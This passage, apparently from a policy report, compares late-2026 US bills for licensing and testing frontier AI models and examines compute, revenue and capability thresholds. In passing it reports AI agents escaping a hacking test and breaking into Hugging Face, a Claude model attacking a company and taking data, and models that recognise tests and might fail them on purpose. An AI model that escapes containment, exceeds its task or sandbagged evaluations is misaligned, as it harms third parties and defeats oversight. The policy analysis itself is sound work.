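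Open-weight models are the most practical protection, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on a customer's own computers. But the strongest ones are Chinese, and a ministry or bank that keeps one in reserve would have to check it for hidden problems and monitor it itself. That requires much the same expertise that Australia's computer society found missing from the government's plan.

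## Licensing and mandatory testing bills, November and December 2026

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. By 4 December, lawmakers had made three new proposals that would let the government block a dangerous frontier model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast models improve. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely more on private verifiers. Meanwhile, the White House gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

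### Congress after the midterms

Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that, before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own AI bill in the lame-duck session. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The July FRONTIER Act was pending in his committee, where Republicans lose the chair in January.

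Even with a Democratic majority, supporters of regulation need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him. On 19 November, some supporters of regulation won the backing of a few Republicans.

That day 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the caucus with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The caucus cannot advance bills itself, but it plans to promote bipartisan legislation and, after a security incident, to bring developers, independent experts and officials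 together to brief members.

The caucus cited midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. Both parties therefore stand to gain from a credible position. Moran has since argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should offer safeguards that still let America move fast. Trahan has argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act.

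The House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December was more partisan. Democrats promised investigations of AI companies and new rules from January, according to Johnson. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies whose models can break into other systems must secure their own, and that they "cannot claim that their models are simply too strong or unpredictable to control". Republicans mostly wanted the government to enforce existing laws first.

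The investigations may have an effect before any law does, because a committee's majority can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Democrats could demand the companies' records of the summer's break-ins, or the testing framework that the White House has kept unpublished since August. The White House could resist releasing the framework, and the dispute might continue after the framework is no longer in effect.

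### The Cantwell–Rounds letter

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, were more worried about defending against attacks than about model releases. On 17 November they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the White House's AI task force. They warned that AI can find software weaknesses and help attackers exploit them faster than many organisations can respond. Even when a fix exists, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months.

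Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, describe what the senators asked for:

- AI tools that continuously look for flaws, write and test repairs, and block attacks before they spread;
- security standards for autonomous agents;
- a meeting of AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies;
- a "grand challenge" to show how much AI can shorten the time between finding a critical flaw and protecting systems against it.

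They wanted CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to get the tools into banks, hospitals, utilities and government offices. An industry source had complained in May about giving such work to the Treasury.

Agents increasingly log in to customers' bank accounts, and several banks have said they can't tell whether an agent is working for the customer or has gone rogue. The request for agent standards is a response to this problem, which testing the underlying model before release would not solve.

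Days before the letter, the FBI had warned about a Chinese tool that automates much of a break-in. Attackers had used it dozens of times in Japan, South Korea and the United States. An American licensing law would do nothing about such a tool. That is a good reason to spend money on defence, whatever Congress decides about model releases.

On the day of the letter, Clayton told Fox Business that hurried repairs had caused recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines. He said organisations were taking systems down to fix flaws that AI scanners had found, and some systems did not come back as expected. If he is right, holding back a powerful model for a few months improves defences less than the length of the delay suggests, because many organisations cannot safely make repairs that fast.

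### The three bills compared

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They would also leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

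In the table, "July" marks a term from that earlier version, which Trahan's revision may have changed. A dash marks a point missing from the published comparison.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Regulator | New body in Commerce | New body in Commerce, with a large role for CAISI | New body in Commerce |
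| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before release | Before internal use and before release | At least every six months for the largest developers (July) |
| Who can block a model | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, over an imminent catastrophic risk (July) |
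| Penalties | — | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | Up to $1 million a day for reporting failures and $10 million a day for defying an order (July) |
| Appeals | — | Sponsors promise due process | A hearing inside Commerce, then federal court once an order is final (July) |
| State law | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand | Stronger state laws stand |

Hashim and colleagues rank SAFE as the strongest. It reaches furthest into a company, but MONITOR is at least as strict at release because a developer cannot proceed without approval.

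### Approval under the MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package", according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026) had described one of the act's ideas in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that one of the most promising suggestions was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted a law because he thought Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

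Under his bill, private verifiers would do the testing and the government would decide on approval, so the government would not have to hire hundreds of testers. But a verifier's opinion would matter more than under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer's release could depend on it. If developers could choose their verifiers, they would have an even stronger reason to prefer a lenient one.

Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes how officials handled GPT-5.6, but a statute can also bind the officials. The questions about fair procedure that five senators asked the administration in August are a good test of any licensing bill, including Schiff's.

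The regulator would get only one chance to block an open-weight model, because withdrawing approval achieves little once the weights are public. A cautious official would probably refuse approval in any doubtful case.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, the day the caucus launched, and a discussion draft followed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs objected that companies now write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Companies would also have to disclose how they use AI to do research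 autonomously, according to Johnson.

The most unusual provision would embed government evaluators in the companies, much as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An evaluator who works in the building could notice that a company had switched off its usual monitors for a test, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face attack, while a visiting auditor might see only the written plan.

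Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day can also come to see things the company's way, and some may hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help with the first problem, but they would have to learn a new company's systems every year or two. The government can hardly spare that time when so few people can do this work.

Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That is a much lower threshold than the imminent catastrophic risk required by the July FRONTIER Act. Officials could act on moderate dangers, and could act on thin evidence as they did in June. The sponsors promise "due process", and with a standard this loose, much depends on how the final text provides it.

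The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This avoids the problem of proving intent under hacking law. Under this rule, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to pay for rebuilding its servers without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

Maloy presents the bill in more conservative terms. She says that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their models are widely used, and that Utah and other states could still set their own safeguards. Maloy is a Republican, and SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte, who led the July FRONTIER Act with her, but he has not formally joined the revised bill.

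### One model under each bill

To compare the three bills, suppose that all their rules are in force and a company large enough to face the strictest duties in each bill trains a new model. The model is better at exploiting software flaws than any before it. The company's classifiers block most hacking requests, but testers keep finding ways around them.

During training, SAFE would already let officials limit the computing power used for the model or require people to supervise any AI that helped build it. MONITOR's approval requirement would not yet apply. The July FRONTIER Act would require the company to publish a safety framework and have a verifier assess it, and would let the Secretary halt development only over an imminent catastrophe.

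SAFE would require government evaluators to test the model before the company's own engineers could use it. Under MONITOR, the engineers could presumably start at once, because the bill requires approval before release. FRONTIER's July text would also let them start, but the company would have to send Commerce regular summaries of the risks, and the company's verifier could examine the model.

This stage matters most for break-ins like the one in the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test. Even SAFE leaves it unclear whether such a test counts as internal deployment. If it doesn't, a company could run the same test before any evaluator had seen the model. If it does, evaluators would have to test the model before the company could, which makes little sense. The bill could avoid this problem by requiring a sealed environment and live monitoring for the company's first tests.

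If testers report that a model's safeguards fail in some cases, MONITOR would make the company wait to release it until the regulator is satisfied. Under SAFE, the company would have to meet the federal standard, and the Secretary could block the model even then. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal standards, so the company could release the model over its verifier's objections unless the government used its power to block it.

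The bills also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. If the regulator is overworked, MONITOR keeps safe models off the market along with dangerous ones, while FRONTIER lets both through. SAFE could also cause delays, since evaluators have to finish testing before a company can deploy its model. Anyone who expects the government to be short of experts for years has to decide whether it is worse to block safe models or to release dangerous ones.

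Months after the model's release, an agent running on it breaks into a hospital's billing system while doing an unrelated job. Under SAFE, the hospital could seek damages from the developer, which would also have to report the incident. Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer would have 72 hours to report it as a loss of control, but the damage would be far too small for an emergency order. In all three cases, a state with a stricter law could bring its own action.

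### Limits on the pace of development

SAFE is the first bill that would directly regulate how fast AI improves, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

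The second power addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. People might lose the ability to check each step. Dario Amodei and other chief executives called for slower development in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever a rival pulls ahead. A legal limit would apply to every American developer, so none would lose customers to another by obeying it.

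A unilateral American limit would not apply to developers in China. Nobody has a convincing answer to this problem without an international agreement, and the drawbacks of a unilateral limit grow as Chinese models get closer to American ones.

A limit on growth in capabilities is also hard to write, because a company often learns that a model exceeds the limit only after training it. Officials can measure computing power in advance, but it is only a rough guide to capability. The oversight rule looks more practical, since an inspector can check whether a person reviewed an experiment before it ran, though this would not show that the person understood it.

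Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable SAFE's biggest weakness. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is longer than the time between the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, when people still had to direct Claude, and the draft's publication. Some delay is unavoidable because evaluators are hard to hire and standards take time to write, but Congress could bring forward simpler duties, such as requiring companies to report their own break-ins.

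### The SI Force and its auditors

Trump acted without waiting for Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, at the start of December Clayton's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the task force Cantwell and Rounds wrote to, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

The deadline most likely depends on the September accord, in which six companies promised outside audits. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits. The accord is voluntary, applies only to the companies that signed it, and sets no penalty, so a signatory that misses the date would break a public promise and probably nothing more.

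Companies may comply anyway. After the export controls on Anthropic, no developer wants to risk the government's response to a missed deadline. Such informal pressure works quickly and leaves companies no formal order to challenge in court.

A deadline about four weeks away will strain the supply of auditors more than it tests the companies, because auditors are scarce and all the developers will be looking for one at the same time. Some will probably hire whoever is available, so a signed contract on 31 December will show that a developer has an auditor, but little about how thorough the audit will be.

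One argument for starting this way is that an auditor hired now could have a year's experience before any of the three bills required one. The early audits would also show Congress what outsiders can find, but only if they were published, and publication is not among the accord's four promises.

### The cryptography disclosures

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages, passwords and payments secret by making them impractical to decode without a key. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they told the US government first. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or describe the methods, which the companies withheld.

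The two companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Hashim and colleagues linked this warning to disclosures from the two companies. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. These findings are separate from the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November.

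Supporters of central control can point out how much depended on two companies' judgement. No federal law required them to tell anyone. A less careful developer could have published the method or let it be stolen. A release licence would have come too late, because the models had made the discoveries before anyone proposed to release them. Of the three bills, only SAFE would clearly put government evaluators in the company at that stage.

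Opponents can cite the same facts. Two competitors recognised a danger, told the government and kept the details secret, though no law required them to. If rules had slowed them down, a foreign government might have found the weaknesses first and told nobody. A legal duty to report could also have spread the secret among more officials.

The episode reflects well on leading developers and is good evidence that they will cooperate over a discovery, but it is much weaker evidence that they will cooperate over a failure. OpenAI was far less prompt in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. A reporting law is most useful for news that a company would prefer to keep quiet, and the July FRONTIER Act was written for that kind of news. A mathematical discovery would not have fitted any of its four types of reportable incident. A new bill could add a type for such discoveries, with a secure channel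 and a short list of recipients.

Deciding who should be on that list is difficult. The NSA understands cryptography better than any other agency, but it also breaks codes, so it can use weaknesses that others want repaired. In this case it pressed for faster repairs. Allied governments could find out only if Washington told them.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long in any case. If open-weight models lag about as far behind closed models in mathematics as they do in hacking, a model that anyone can download might find them by the spring or summer of 2027.

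### What had become law

Congress had enacted none of these bills by 5 December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. Any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

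The laws in place were all state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted oversight of frontier models, based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Florida sought to bar one company, OpenAI, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues.

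A federal minimum would still allow attempts like Florida's. A company cannot train one model for Florida and another for everyone else, so a state that stopped a developer from training would stop it for the whole country. Jacobs and Maloy want states to be free to go further than Congress. Developers will reply that the strictest state would then set national policy, and Ted Cruz, who made preemption a condition of the Senate talks, is likely to agree.

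## How a law decides which models it covers

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill apply only to models trained with more operations than that, so they exclude some models their sponsors presumably wanted to cover. Lawmakers could instead use tests based on how much money a company has or what a model can do, but those tests also have gaps.

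### Why lawmakers chose computing power

Biden's 2023 order set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The order gave no reason for the exact figure. Public estimates put the training of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold probably exempted every model on sale at the time and would cover the next generation.

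Computing power is a convenient way to decide which models a law covers because a developer has to plan and pay for it before training starts. The definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page include a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, so the company's duties can begin before its model is finished. The threshold also leaves out small firms and university laboratories. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, credits the law's computing and revenue thresholds with giving it a clear scope, though the foundation thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

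### What counts towards the total

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act adds up the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and has a frontier model, although neither stage would be enough alone.

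The count gives every operation the same weight, even though some cost more than others. Chips can typically do about twice as many operations in the same time if they use less precise numbers, so two training runs that cost the same can end up on different sides of the threshold.

Outsiders usually cannot check the total, so a regulator would need the developer's own records. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* uses figures from Epoch AI, which estimates computing from a company's hardware when the company has not published a number. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26, but Our World in Data notes that roughly half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

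### Anthropic's disclosure

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data that AI companies normally keep secret. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid improvement in training methods.

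Anthropic did not say which models fell below the threshold. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable were above it and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below. If he is right, the FRONTIER Act would not have required Anthropic to report that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company and taken customer data. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer because of its larger models, but the Act's definition of loss of control covers only frontier models.

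Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said that reliance on the computing threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The computing threshold can be only part of the explanation, because California's rules also require death or injury before loss of control counts. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Lowering the computing threshold without changing the harm rule would not have made OpenAI report the break-in.

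Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this threshold to cover more models from Anthropic than from most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, the threshold would not give Anthropic an obvious advantage.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training methods become about six times more efficient each year. To compare models that had taken different tests, they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula is

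score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The common scale makes it possible to ask how much computing power models of different dates needed to reach the same capability.

At a sixfold yearly gain, the computing needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations falls as follows:

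| Time since the original model | Operations needed to match it |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

On these figures, efficiency improves tenfold in about 15 months. If Congress adopted Anthropic's threshold of 10^25, then by the spring of 2028 a developer could match today's 10^26 model while staying below the threshold.

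The real decline could be slower, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A method that makes a run of 10^26 operations six times more efficient may do less for a run of 10^24, so the later rows of the table are less certain than the first two.

A fixed threshold can miss highly capable small models, and it can also become too broad over time. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so more companies will exceed 10^26 operations, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned clients about this kind of expansion in scope.

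California's technology department has to review the definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold directly, but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If dangerous models fell below the threshold because of those advances, the Under Secretary could only ask Congress for a new law.

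The one-way rule sensibly stops an agency from extending its own reach to thousands of small developers. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that covering too few models is the more urgent error. Congress could let the agency lower the threshold, but only as far as a stated minimum, such as 10^24.

### Revenue and spending

Most of the laws and bills add a financial test to spare small companies the heaviest duties. California's revenue test and the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests both include affiliates, so a company could not avoid those duties by moving its research to a subsidiary. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the cost of the computing power and the company's revenue instead of a count of operations.

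Accountants can check revenue and spending more easily than officials can check a training run. But revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply. Spending is more closely related to the risk, although efficiency gains that reduce the operations needed to train a model also reduce the cost.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly. Excluding those costs would fix this small perverse effect, but it would lead to some arguments about what counts as security.

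### Measuring the danger directly

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA instead uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models are "covered". The benchmark measures hacking ability more directly than any count of training operations, but a model that was poor at hacking and good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Each kind of danger needs its own test, and some tests are slow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices carry out the steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This kind of trial takes longer than a hacking benchmark, which can run overnight, because it needs human participants.

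A single score for general ability would be simpler but would miss specialized models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that used images. A model trained mainly to write exploits could have a modest overall score and still be dangerous.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A law could use the same measure.

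Kaplan answered that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns afterwards. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is clear enough to show that loss is a poor trigger on its own. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks.

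Anthropic would combine tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to building new systems. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into a statute.

### Three imagined models

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose that three companies each finish a model:

- *The efficient model* took 4 × 10^25 operations and is excellent at hacking. Its developer is an American start-up with no revenue that has spent $600 million.
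- *The large model* took 3 × 10^26 operations and is weak at hacking. Its developer earns $8 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI in three years.
- *The foreign model* took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and is good at hacking. Its developer earns $300 million a year, has spent $2 billion, and has published the weights without hosting the model.

| Trigger | Efficient model | Large model | Foreign model |
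|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Missed | Covered | Covered, if officials can establish the number |
| More than 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered, if officials can establish the number |
| California's test for large developers | Missed | Covered | Missed, because revenue is too low |
| FRONTIER Act's tiers (July) | Missed | Highest tier | Middle tier |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Missed | Covered | Missed |
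| Hacking benchmark | Covered | Missed | Meets the test, though the White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models |

The efficient model is the most worrying result because, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an emergency order against it even if it were about to cause a catastrophe. That power applies only to frontier models. The clause that stops the President from using other powers also applies only to frontier models, so officials would probably use export law, as they did in June.

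Covering the large model does little harm if its developer only has to publish a report, but more if the developer has to wait for approval, as under Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. A rough threshold is therefore more acceptable for reporting than for licensing.

Testing has an advantage with the foreign model because officials could download it and measure its hacking skill without knowing how its developer trained it. They would still have trouble making a foreign company obey the law, whatever criterion the law used to decide coverage.

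### The costs of relying on tests

Developers cannot run a secret benchmark themselves, so the start-up in the example might finish its model before learning from the NSA that it is covered. The June order lets developers ask during development, but the answer can change if later training adds the skill in question. A company can plan in advance whether training will use 10^26 operations, but it often discovers what a model can do only by building it. Investors would have to account for that uncertainty.

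Companies can also keep evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence, but the public could not judge whether the regulator had applied the threshold fairly.

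Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. AISI found in October that newer Claude models stated more often that they were being tested. This casts most doubt on tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of ability are more robust because a model cannot fake completing a difficult attack. But it can fail on purpose, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could train it to fail, so a high score is better evidence of a model's ability than a low one.

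Low scores can also come from weak testing. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 could not run all their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. Better tools or more attempts might have raised its scores. A law would have to specify how hard testers must try, and that standard would need updating as methods improve.

Errors caused by chance are easier to reduce, because testers can run more attempts. Suppose a law covers any model that completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. With ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 60% would be wrongly left out about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 40% would be wrongly covered more than one time in three. With 100 attempts, each error would happen only 2 or 3% of the time. AISI paid about $85 for one long attack with a Claude model, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $8,500.

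A capability threshold only requires testers to tell whether a model is above or below it. The SAFE AI Act's proposed "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" would also require a unit that represents the same amount of improvement for weak and strong models. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has such a unit. Officials could instead forbid a company from building a model that passes a particular test before a certain date.

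### Using more than one trigger

Lawmakers could use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need stricter control. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, both the efficient and the large model would be tested, but only the efficient one would then face heavier duties. The EU's AI Act already allows some of this flexibility, since the European Commission can designate a model below the act's threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, and can revise the threshold as technology changes.

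This approach would send more models to testers, who are already scarce. It would still miss a strong model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations unless officials heard about it some other way.

Incident reporting rules could work without a model threshold, because a break-in is itself evidence that the agent is capable of one. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to cover models still in training or evaluation if their conduct could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would fix the harm rule that exempted the summer's break-ins. But the proposal still applies only to frontier models, so unless California also changed that definition, a developer would not have to report the same attack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below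 the threshold.
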